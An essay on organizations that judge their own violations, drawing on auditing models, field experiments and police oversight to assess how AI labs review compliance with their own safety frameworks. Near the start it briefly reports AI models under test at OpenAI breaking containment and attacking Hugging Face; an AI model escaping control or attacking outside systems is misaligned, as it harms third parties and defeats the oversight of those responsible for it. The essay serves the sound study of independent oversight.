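# When organizations judge their own safety violations, and what AI labs can learn from it

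## What it means for an organization to judge its own violations

Self-adjudication means that an organization investigates and decides whether it or one of its members broke a rule, using people it appoints and can remove. Churches, universities, police forces and sports bodies have long worked this way, though many have since handed part or all of the job to outsiders. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems (AI labs) mostly still judge themselves. They write rules about how dangerous a system may become before they must add protections or stop, then decide whether they have followed those rules.

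An organization judges its own violations when it decides whether it broke rules that it made. This departs from the old legal maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Organizations do it all the time, often for decent reasons. Insiders know the work, hold the records and can act within hours, while an outsider may need weeks to learn what the records mean. The alternative is independent adjudication, where the decision belongs to a body that the organization does not appoint, direct or fund at will. Many real arrangements fall between the two. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounted how AI models under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke containment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then brought in outside researchers, but it chose them, chose what they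 saw and kept the decision on what to do next, as Jackson and Ford (2026) emphasized in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

### The steps of a case

Any adjudication, from a parish complaint to a doping charge, follows roughly the same steps. Somebody reports a suspected violation. At intake, somebody decides whether the report describes a breach of a rule and whether it deserves an investigation. Investigators then collect documents, data and testimony. A decider makes the finding, which is whether a violation occurred. If it did, somebody sets a sanction. The losing side may be able to appeal. Finally, somebody decides whether to publish all, part or none of the result.

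Intake deserves as much suspicion as the investigation and the finding, though debates about independence usually focus on those two later stages. When an official closes a complaint at intake, it never reaches a finding, so there is no acquittal to criticize.

The sequence at an AI lab looks much the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, reports of a safety incident can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI then decides whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, investigates the root cause, scope and impact, and finally analyzes whether the law requires it to tell the authorities. Outsiders can therefore start a case, but OpenAI handles it from there, including deciding whether it has to notify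 a regulator.

### Four arrangements

Each of the seven steps can happen inside or outside the organization, which makes 128 combinations possible. Most of the differences that matter come from who investigates and who makes the finding, and these two choices give four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who investigates | Who makes the finding | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly internal | The organization | The organization | Read whatever it publishes |
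| Internal with outside review | The organization | The organization | Examine the file afterwards, criticize it, sometimes send it back |
| Outside investigator, internal decision | An outsider whom the organization invites or hires | The organization | Establish facts in a report that the organization may reject |
| Wholly external | An outside body | An outside body | Decide the case, and often the sanction too |

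The wholly internal arrangement is self-adjudication, the wholly external one is independent adjudication, and the two in the middle are hybrids.

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to independence. An outside reviewer who can reopen any case and see any file may constrain an organization more than a famous investigator whose report the organization ignores. Even a tribunal made up entirely of retired judges from outside a sports federation is not independent if the federation picks a new panel for each case.

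### Judging a member and judging oneself

The term "self-adjudication" covers two quite different cases. In one, the organization judges a member, such as a constable accused of hitting a prisoner or a professor accused of inventing data. The organization has a stake in the outcome, but the judge is somewhat separate from the suspect, and either verdict can serve the organization's interests. A police force can protect its reputation by clearing the constable, or by sacking him quickly and telling everyone that he was one bad officer.

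In the other case, the organization judges itself and does not have that distance. The dispute is over what its leaders approved, ignored or hid, and the people who would normally appoint the investigator are the ones the investigator should question.

Churches, universities, police forces and sports bodies mostly judge their members, but they end up judging themselves when their leaders knew about the misconduct. Suppose a bishop receives a complaint against a priest and finds a letter in the file showing that the previous bishop received the same complaint and moved the priest to another parish. Any finding against the priest is now also evidence against the diocese. The same officials are still following the same procedure, and quite possibly nobody has noticed that the diocese has become a suspect.

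AI labs mostly judge themselves from the start. To see why, it helps to know what their rules look like and who applies them.

### The rules and committees of an AI lab

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. It defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical." A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and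 build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical, the first time the company had placed one of its models at that level.

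The decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a finding. Test results inform it, but OpenAI also describes it as a holistic judgment based on all the available evidence. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Competent people could disagree about that, and a great deal of money may depend on the answer.

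Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, often before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research, where the company confines models to sealed environments, and release to customers. This stage matters here because outsiders cannot see it and failures do occur in it. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited staff use of a model built for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that it had paused access. The legal framework of May 2026 covers internal deployment only partly. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to released models and "in some cases internally", for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

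A safety committee is a group of directors, executives or staff that reviews safety decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, makes recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes every final decision on whether to deploy, although the board may reverse it.

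Because of that last rule, labs rarely get to judge only an individual member. An allegation that a lab released a model without the safeguards its framework demands concerns a decision by the company's leaders, so there is no lower-ranking employee to blame. Investigating what an AI agent did and why is valuable after it does something alarming, but this doesn't establish whether the company kept its own rules, however tempting it is to treat the agent as the member at fault. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, supplied the main outside account of the July 2026 incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents, but not OpenAI's own investigation process or planned remedies.

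### What makes one arrangement differ from another

Labels such as "independent panel" or "external review" tell an outsider little. The following features tell more.

- Appointment and removal: who picks the investigators and deciders, for how long, and who can dismiss them. A decider with a short renewable term has to think about the renewal.
- Payment, which includes fees, salaries, the hope of further work and help in kind. METR took no money from OpenAI, for instance, but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000.
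- Control of scope, meaning the dates, events, people and questions that an investigation may examine. This may be the cheapest way to shape a result, because every sentence in the report can be true. OpenAI set the dates that METR could look at.
- Access to evidence. An investigator who can demand records is in a different position from one who must ask for them, and neither can ask for a record without knowing that it exists.
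- Separation of investigator from decider. Someone who has spent months building a case, or months failing to find one, is poorly placed to weigh it afresh.
- Power to bind: whether the organization must accept the finding or may treat it as advice.
- Publication: who decides what outsiders read, who can black out passages, and whether the full reasoning appears or only the result.
- Time limits. A deadline can stop an organization from burying a case. It can also stop an investigator from finishing one, and a rule against old complaints can shut out the very cases in which leaders kept quiet for longest.
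- Appeal, and who has the right to it. Many systems let the accused appeal and give the complainant nothing, so that only findings of guilt ever get a second look.

Strength in one feature does not simply make up for weakness in another. A tribunal that can make binding decisions is of little use if the organization decides which cases it hears. Full access helps an investigator less if the organization can remove them before the report is due.

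Researchers on AI governance have reached a similar list from a different starting point. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, starts from the point that the risks of advanced models depend on how labs use and govern them internally, and proposes that independent evaluators work inside a lab with access like an employee's. It covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. These do not include a power to bind the lab. The assessors would publish reports and raise alarms, so the scheme is one of the hybrids.

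### Two senses of credibility

A finding is credible if it is likely to be correct and informed outsiders have reason to believe it. An honest internal panel may clear an innocent officer after careful work, but outsiders may still have no reason to accept the result, because a dishonest panel would have announced the same thing. Outsiders may also have reason to believe an unreliable finding, as when a distinguished external reviewer signs a report without having seen the documents that mattered. Public acceptance is a poor guide to either property, since a confident press release can persuade people who know nothing about how the investigation was run.

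Some invented numbers show how much a body's independence matters to an outsider. Suppose she starts out thinking that a violation is as likely as not. An independent body confirms 90% of real violations and clears 95% of innocent suspects. If it announces that no violation occurred, the chance that one did falls to about 10% (10 ÷ (10 + 95)). A dependent body confirms only 20% of real violations and clears 99% of innocent suspects. The same announcement from this body lowers the chance only to about 45% (80 ÷ (80 + 99)), so she learns almost nothing from it, even though it is more likely right than wrong.

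If the dependent body finds that a violation did occur, the chance that it is right is about 95% (20 ÷ (20 + 1)), because such a body almost never finds against the organization it depends on by mistake. An organization's admissions are therefore far easier to believe than its acquittals of itself. This reasoning doesn't hold when the organization judges one of its members, because blaming one person may be convenient for the organization.

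### Why the sustain rate says so little

The number that people most often reach for in comparing systems is the sustain rate, the share of complaints in which a violation is found. It is a poor measure of credibility in either sense. Write *p* for the share of complaints that are true, *s* for the share of true complaints that the body upholds, and *f* for the share of false complaints that it upholds by mistake. Then

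sustain rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

This single equation has three unknowns, and the public normally sees only the left-hand side. For example, three imaginary police forces could each receive 1,000 complaints and sustain 10% of them.

| | True complaints | True ones upheld | False ones upheld | True ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Force B | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
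| Force C | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

All three forces would publish the same figure, but their decisions differ in accuracy. Force A gets every case right. In Force B, half of the complaints are true, but investigators uphold only a fifth of those, so 400 people have genuine complaints rejected. Force C's decisions are no better than chance, and nine out of ten officers it finds guilty are innocent.

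Changes in the rate are hardly easier to interpret. If Force B's intake desk starts to close 400 of its 500 false complaints before anyone counts them, the force upholds 100 complaints out of 600 and its rate rises to nearly 17%, even though its findings haven't changed. A new outside body may also attract complaints from people who wouldn't have trusted the old one, and the share of those complaints that are true may be higher or lower than usual.

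Reopening rejected complaints gives better evidence. If independent readers reviewed a random sample of 100 from each force, they should find no true complaints in Force A, about 44 in Force B and about 10 in Force C. But they cannot recover testimony that the original investigator never took. The method also needs many comparable cases, which police forces have and AI labs do not. A lab that judges a handful of models and incidents a year has too few cases to compute a useful rate, so outsiders deciding how far to trust its findings have to look mainly at who made them and on what terms.

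## Models and experiments on judges who depend on those they judge

An outsider who has to judge a finding by who made it needs some idea of how much the source matters. Since at least the early 1990s, economists have modelled judges who depend on those they judge, usually with company auditors or stockbrokers in mind. These models are useful mainly because they require the modeller to state what a dependent judge gains from each verdict. Good experiments are scarcer, and only one of those on working professionals, a study of pollution auditors in India, compared real verdicts with independent measurements of the same thing.

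### Auditors who can collude

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled a company whose manager knows things that the shareholders don't. The shareholders can use an auditor's report when they write the manager's contract. But the audit is imperfect, so even an honest auditor sometimes misses things. The manager can therefore bribe a dishonest auditor for a clean report, and the auditor can claim to have found nothing.

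If a bad report brings the manager a punishment *F*, he will pay the auditor up to *F* to avoid it, so the shareholders have to make honesty worth at least *F* to the auditor. Doubling the punishment deters the manager more, but it also doubles the largest bribe he will offer. Kofman and Lawarrée concluded that shareholders shouldn't aim for maximum deterrence even if they could punish without limit.

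A renewed contract, a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues can influence a judge just as a cash bribe would, and the people who offer it may not think of it as a bribe. Harsher penalties for safety violations will therefore be less effective than one might hope as long as the accused has something to offer the judge.

Kofman and Lawarrée also distinguished internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, from external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. The usual argument for insiders, however, is that they know more. In later models of self-regulation, this knowledge is another cost advantage, because an outsider can learn most of it but must spend time and money to do so.

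### Why a self-regulator enforces laxly

A self-regulator is a body through which an industry or profession polices its own members. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models one that enforces rules against fraud, as the New York Stock Exchange did under powers delegated by the US government. The self-regulator chooses how often to investigate members and how to punish them, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible. In the model, it investigates less often than customers would choose, and its control over enforcement gives market power to members who otherwise compete with each other.

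*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turned the model into an experiment. A client gives an agent money to invest. The outcome is either 200 or 20, and only the agent sees which. When it is 200, he can report 20 and keep the other 180.

The client can keep him honest by promising a success fee *f* whenever he reports the high outcome. How large the fee has to be depends on *p*, the share of low reports that somebody investigates. If an investigation takes everything from a liar, honesty pays when

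*u*(*f*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *u*(180)

where *u* is the value that the agent places on money. Van Koten and Ortmann assumed a typical degree of risk aversion, under which *u* grows with the square root of the amount, and the smallest sufficient fee is then (1 − *p*)² × 180. With no investigations the client has to offer the full 180. If the regulator investigates 32% of low reports, the fee falls to about 83, and at 67% it falls to about 20.

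Lax enforcement therefore works like a price increase. The self-regulator does some enforcement, because with none the price would be so high that too few clients would come, but it does much less than clients want. No agent in this model cheats, since the fee makes honesty worthwhile. An observer who counted proven frauds would find none and might conclude that the self-regulator was doing a very good job.

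DeMarzo and colleagues then added a government that can also investigate, but at higher cost because it has less access to information. The table gives the payoffs in Van Koten and Ortmann's main version, where an investigation costs the self-regulator 10 and the government 40. In each cell, the first number is the self-regulator's payoff and the second is that of the government, which cares about the clients.

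| Self-regulator investigates | Government: none | Government: low (32%) | Government: high (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Low (32%) | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| High (67%) | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Without a government, the self-regulator gets 10 from doing nothing, 17 from low enforcement and 11 from high enforcement, so it picks the low level. The result changes if the self-regulator must commit first and a government then responds. If the self-regulator does nothing, the government's best reply is the high level, which leaves the self-regulator with 8. If it picks the low level, the government adds enforcement of its own and the self-regulator gets 10. If it picks the high level, the government stays out and the self-regulator gets 11. The self-regulator therefore enforces just strictly enough to keep the government out, and the government never investigates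 anyone.

This result depends heavily on the self-regulator being unable to back out of its promise. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) asks what happens when a self-regulator can announce one policy and carry out another. If the government believes a promise of high enforcement and stays out, the self-regulator can quietly drop to the low level and earn 17 instead of 11. A sensible government foresees this, ignores the promise and investigates at the high level itself, which leaves the self-regulator with no reason to do anything. The self-regulator then earns 8 and the government 6, whereas an enforceable promise would have given them 11 and 13.

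Van Koten's remedy requires the government to check that the self-regulator does what it announced and to punish it if it doesn't, but the government need not take over the investigations or write the rules. In the journal version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), he noted that US securities regulation already has both layers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulator, oversees brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees both the brokers and the Authority.

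An AI lab's safety framework is an announcement of this kind. Outsiders can read the text in advance but learn how the lab applied it only afterwards, if at all. The comparison is imperfect because a lab judges itself and has no separate members to protect. The threat also has to be real. A government without the staff or technical knowledge to investigate gives a lab little reason to be strict, even if its laws are tough.

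Experiments at the University of Economics in Prague have tested both versions of the game. Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 participants play in pairs for ten rounds, with the self-regulator moving first. In the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. The players in the government's role nearly always gave the best reply, while those in the self-regulator's role had to think a step ahead and often failed to. Van Koten then had 216 participants choose simultaneously, so that nobody could rely on a promise. In the last few rounds, 75% to 85% of pairs in the main version reached the outcome that is worse for both. Both experiments gave participants the payoffs in a ready-made table with neutral labels. The results are decent evidence that people can reach the equilibrium of a small game, but they don't show that any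 real industry faces these payoffs.

Customers can even be worse off with self-regulation than without it. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) compared two ways of keeping an agent honest. An investigation costs money but punishes only agents who committed fraud. Customers can also punish an agent through its reputation, without an investigation, but this may hurt honest agents who were unlucky. When a self-regulator promises to investigate, its investigations can replace the reputational penalty, which benefits agents and harms their customers. An AI lab's internal review could have the same effect if customers stop asking questions because of it.

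### When a self-regulator exposes wrongdoing

So far the self-regulator has only decided how hard to look. Javier Núñez, an economist at the University of Chile, studied what it does after it finds fraud. The public sees only whether the self-regulator exposes a case, not how much fraud there is or how vigilant the self-regulator is. The self-regulator wants to appear vigilant. Exposing a fraud can help, but it can also suggest that fraud is widespread.

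Whether an exposed fraud should raise or lower the public's opinion of the body that exposed it depends on a calculation the public can't do. A vigilant body might catch 90% of cheats. If fear of it keeps cheating down to 10 members in 100, it catches 9. A lax body might catch only 30%, but if 50 members in 100 cheat, it catches 15. The lax body then has more frauds to expose, so someone who reads about one should think somewhat worse of the body that exposed it. If fear deterred fewer members, the vigilant body could catch more cheats than the lax one, and the reader should then think better of the body that exposed the fraud.

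Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, reduced this to a simple game. A self-regulator is vigilant (H) or lax (L) with equal probability, and it detects fraud with probability *P*<sub>H</sub> or *P*<sub>L</sub>. If both types always disclose what they find, the chance that a disclosing body is vigilant is

*P*<sub>H</sub> ÷ (*P*<sub>H</sub> + *P*<sub>L</sub>)

If vigilant bodies detect a violation with probability *P*<sub>H</sub> = 0.8 and less vigilant ones with probability *P*<sub>L</sub> = 0.2, disclosure raises the public's belief in vigilance from 50% to 80%, so both types want to disclose. If the two probabilities are swapped, disclosure lowers that belief to 20%, and both types cover up. Cover-up is also an equilibrium when vigilant bodies detect more, but only if the public holds rather strange beliefs about why anybody would disclose.

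They tested this with 204 students in Chile. In each session, half the students played self-regulators and half played the public, usually for 42 rounds. The self-regulators earned money when the public thought they were vigilant, and the public earned money for being right. The results below come from the sessions that described the situation as an organization checking the quality of its members' service.

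| What participants knew | Detected cases that self-regulators disclosed | Disclosures that the public took as a sign of vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Told that vigilant bodies detect more | 88% | 84% |
| Told that lax bodies detect more | 35% | 21% |
| Not told (vigilant bodies did detect more) | 73% | 65% |
| Not told (lax bodies did detect more) | 50% | 45% |

Participants who knew the odds behaved roughly as the model predicts, though self-regulators disclosed too often when disclosure hurt them. Those who didn't know the odds, as is usual outside a laboratory, had no consistent strategy. They learned slowly over the rounds, even with an unrealistically wide gap between 0.2 and 0.8. In sessions with abstract wording, the uninformed participants hardly distinguished the two situations.

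Lima and Núñez concluded that reputation alone gives a self-regulator weak and ambiguous reasons to expose its members. That seems right, and it weakens the common argument that a lab will report its own failures because honesty helps its reputation. If a lab reports that one of its models escaped from a test environment, some readers will credit it with good monitoring, and others will conclude that it builds bad test environments. The lab cannot know beforehand which group will be larger.

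Even when exposure does help a self-regulator's reputation, the accused may pay it to stay silent. *Can self regulation work?* (Núñez, 2007) adds a member who can offer a bribe to avoid outside punishment, and shows that the bribe can succeed when the self-regulator would otherwise have exposed him. It also finds that a bribed self-regulator still produces more vigilance and less fraud than no self-regulation. This makes sense, since a member who has to buy silence profits less from his fraud. The earlier *A Repeated Game of Self Regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models repeated dealings between a self-regulator and its customers, and finds that public regulation running alongside can strengthen the self-regulator's own reasons to monitor. Together with DeMarzo and colleagues' result, this suggests that internal and external judges can complement each other, and that abolishing internal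 review when an outside body arrives would be a mistake.

### How much a clearance is worth

The models explain why a dependent judge might hide what he finds. An outsider can calculate how much to discount the judge's verdicts for that reason.

Let *k* be the share of real violations that a judge would uncover, and *b* the share of those discoveries that he buries. He upholds *k* × (1 − *b*) of real violations and clears the rest. An insider who uncovers every violation but buries four out of five upholds 20%. An outsider who misses a fifth of the violations but buries nothing upholds 80%, so he is a much better judge despite knowing less. An outsider who buries nothing does better than this insider as long as he can uncover more than a fifth of the violations. If he doesn't know which records exist or can't make sense of them, he may uncover less than that, and then the insider is the better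 judge.

If the prior chance of a violation is 30%, then in 1,000 cases 300 suspects are guilty and 700 are innocent. Each judge clears 95% of the innocent, or 665 people. The outsider also clears 60 of the guilty, so 60 of his 725 clearances are wrong, and a clearance from him lowers the chance of a violation from 30% to about 8%. The insider clears 240 of the guilty, so 240 of his 905 clearances are wrong, and a clearance from him lowers the chance only to about 27%.

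| | Outsider (clears 20% of the guilty) | Insider (clears 80% of the guilty) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation beforehand | 30% | 30% |
| Chance after a clearance | 8% | 27% |
| Chance after a finding of violation | 87% | 63% |

So when a lab with a judge like the insider clears itself, an outsider should barely change her mind, as in the earlier example with a 50% prior. A second internal panel doesn't help much, because under the same pressure it will tend to hide the same discoveries as the first.

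An honest lab arguably loses the most, because outsiders can't see its *b* and will discount its clearances like any other lab's. It therefore has a selfish reason to give the decision to someone who outsiders already believe has a low *b*.

The insider's admissions are again stronger evidence than his clearances. When he upholds an allegation, the chance that the violation happened rises from 30% to 63%. That figure is probably too low for a lab judging itself, because it assumes that the judge wrongly convicts 5% of the innocent. If the lab falsely accuses itself in only 1% of innocent cases, its admission raises the chance to about 90%.

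This holds for the violation that the lab admits, but the lab can choose which violations to admit. It may admit to a careless configuration when the real violation was a decision to skip a safeguard, or admit only what a journalist was about to publish. Núñez's models also imply that an admission can be believable and still leave open whether the lab is unusually careful or unusually sloppy.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

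The values of *k* and *b* above are invented. The best evidence on how much a judge's terms of employment distort real findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. Auditors had to visit three times a year and measure emissions. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000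 rupees ($200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so evidently some auditors didn't take them. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly put half of the plants in each region under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

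- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

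Toward the end of the second year, the same agencies also repeated readings at a random sample of plants under the old system, which directly measured how wrong the ordinary audits were. In 29% of readings, auditors had reported a value below the legal limit when the true value was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. On average, the auditors' figures were 0.30 standard deviations lower than the repeated ones.

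Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of 80%. Their figures were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the repeated readings, closing between half and 70% of the original gap. About six months after the last audit, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants had cut pollution the most, presumably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

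Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under one system with his work under the other. The same auditors reported truthfully on one plant and falsified numbers for another, depending on who had chosen and paid them and whether somebody might check, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. All of them were certified outsiders. An outside reviewer whom the organization selects and pays can evidently be about as dependent as an employee, so it matters how AI labs pay their outside reviewers.

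The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues offered some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also cited Di Tella and Schargrodsky's earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. On this evidence, a lab that paid its reviewers well through a neutral fund but let nobody check their work would be taking a risk.

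Other evidence also suggests that payment matters in its own right. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Companies were not randomly assigned to agencies, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat result, but it points in the same direction in a very different industry.

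A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI labs is that deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is partly a matter of judgment, while a pollution reading is a measurement that a second team can repeat. Still, much of that judgment is based on tests, and an outside team could repeat a random sample of a lab's tests, just as the agencies in Gujarat repeated readings.

### Experts who know which side hired them

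The Gujarat auditors were mostly cheating, and presumably knew it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether honest professionals with reputations to protect also favour the side that hires them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some, chosen at random, to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard instruments for assessing risk.

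Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same files higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was wider on the instrument that leaves more to the expert's judgment. The experts were assigned to sides at random, so the gap can't be explained by lawyers choosing experts who already agree with them. In real trials lawyers can do that too, so the total distortion there may well be larger.

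Nobody knew the offenders' true scores, so the experiment could measure the gap between the two groups of experts but not the error of either. The prosecution's experts may have been too harsh, the defence's too lenient, or both. A court hears from both sides and can weigh one bias against the other, but a company that reviews its own conduct normally hires experts for only one side, so nothing offsets their bias. Declaring that the reviewers acted in good faith doesn't answer this objection, even if it's true, because experts can be biased in this way without acting in bad faith.

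### Whether people believe an outside body

None of this evidence addresses whether people believe the verdict, which is the other half of credibility. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in a survey experiment with 2,503 American adults, nearly all of it conducted in late August 2024. Reformers often promote civilian review boards, panels of people from outside the police who examine complaints against officers, as a way to restore trust.

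Each respondent read a short account of a fictional Officer Jones, who had sworn at somebody, used his taser or fired his gun while serving a warrant. The department had investigated, and the police chief had found his conduct appropriate or inappropriate. A third of respondents read only that. The others also read that a civilian board had done its own investigation and had agreed or disagreed with the chief. Schiff and colleagues assigned the resulting six versions at random. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted that the investigation was fair and that the chief would decide fairly in future.

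Mentioning a board raised the average rating of the investigation's fairness by only 0.03 points, well within the margin of error. Only respondents who strongly disliked the police, the people reformers most want to reassure, found the process fairer with a board. Agreement between the board and the chief didn't raise trust in the chief by a statistically significant amount. Disagreement lowered it by 0.35 points when the chief had cleared the officer and by 0.41 when he had found misconduct. Disagreement also lowered trust in the board.

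The verdict mattered more than who delivered it. Chiefs who found against their own officer were trusted 0.42 points more than chiefs who cleared him, which fits the argument that findings against one's own side are easier to believe. But nearly all of this difference came from Democrats, whose trust rose by 0.73 points, while Republicans' trust didn't rise. When the chief and the board disagreed, about two thirds of each party's supporters sided with whichever had reached the verdict their party tends to prefer.

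Schiff and colleagues call boards a net liability if the main aim is to make the police look legitimate. They may be right, but that's a poor reason to avoid boards. The story of Officer Jones never includes what really happened, so respondents had no correct answer to find, and their answers can measure only belief. Respondents also spent just a few minutes on one paragraph about a fictional case, and only 12% knew of a board in their own community. In every version the chief still judged his own officer, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second opinion, and it leaves open what people would think if an outside body made the finding instead. Learning how boards affect actual complaints will take field data on civilian oversight.

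If people are reasoning well, a chief should also lose some trust when a board disagrees with him. In the earlier calculation with a 30% prior, the chance of a violation is about 27% after the insider clears the suspect. If an outsider judges the same case and makes mistakes independently of the insider, that chance drops to about 7% when the outsider also clears the suspect and jumps to about 85% when the outsider finds a violation. In the second case, a person who had trusted the insider should reconsider. A board that could never disagree with the chief would protect his standing perfectly, but its agreement would provide no information. Oddly, the survey respondents gave little weight to agreement. The share of Democrats who accepted a clearance rose from 61% when the chief acted alone to 72% when a board agreed with him. But among Republicans, 86% already accepted the chief's word, and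 the board's agreement added only two points.

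## Police: complaint statistics under internal affairs and civilian oversight

*The Impact of Civilian Investigative Agency Resources* (Fairley, 2024) recounts that by 1913 Chicago had a small group of civilians who investigated hundreds of complaints against police officers each year. Other cities left such cases to senior officers. American cities still differ widely in who handles complaints, so comparing them could provide field evidence that a survey experiment can't. However, most published comparisons are weaker than they look because no city chose its system at random and each counts complaints in its own way.

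### How internal affairs handles a complaint

A police department's internal affairs unit investigates the department's own officers. In 2003, 82% of American city police departments with at least 100 officers had one, according to *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman, 2006), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

*The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force* (Mikdash, 2023) describes how police complaints are investigated in a city of more than half a million people, which Mikdash agreed with the police not to name. An investigator gives the accused officer a written statement of the allegations and interviews him. The department can also make him take a polygraph test, stand in a line-up or disclose his finances. The investigator sustains the allegation if the evidence shows that the act happened and was misconduct, and records it as "not sustained"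 if there is too little evidence either way. He marks it "unfounded" if the act didn't happen, and exonerates the officer if it happened but was lawful. Department policy allows 100 days for the process, and the average case takes about 60.

The unit then recommends a penalty based on guidelines. The penalty requires approval from the chief of police, who may depart from the guidelines. Only the chief can suspend or dismiss anyone.

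Complaint files often contain little more than a complainant's accusation and an officer's denial. Hickman reported that in 2002, large American law enforcement agencies sustained 8% of the force complaints they resolved and classed 34% as "not sustained". An outside investigator would face the same shortage of witnesses, so low sustained rates alone don't prove favouritism.

Many cases also end before anyone weighs the evidence. In a working draft, *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) read more than 9,000 investigation narratives from Philadelphia and found that investigators closed many cases because the complainant had missed a stage of a long process. The public data also hid what people had complained about. Of the complaints the city listed as "departmental violations", 36% were serious charges such as improper searches, improper arrests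 or theft.

### What civilian bodies are able to do

In civilian oversight, people who are not sworn officers take part in handling complaints. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight* divides American oversight bodies into three models, based on research covering 97 of them.

- Investigating bodies (35%) gather the evidence themselves and reach their own conclusions.
- Reviewing bodies (40%) read internal affairs files after the police have finished and may make recommendations to the chief.
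- Auditing bodies (25%) look for patterns across many cases and propose changes to policy or training.

Most oversight bodies of all three kinds only advise. Ba and colleagues found that 69 of the 100 largest American police agencies had a civilian oversight body, and checked what powers those bodies had.

| Power | Bodies that have it (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Receive complaints | 59 |
| Investigate independently | 46 |
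| Demand evidence by subpoena | 42 |
| Recommend discipline | 40 |
| Impose discipline | 5 |

The five were in Cleveland, Detroit, Milwaukee, Rochester and St. Louis County. Everywhere else, a police chief or another official could reject the civilians' conclusions. By this report's definitions, nearly all American civilian oversight is therefore a hybrid, even where the city describes it as independent on its website.

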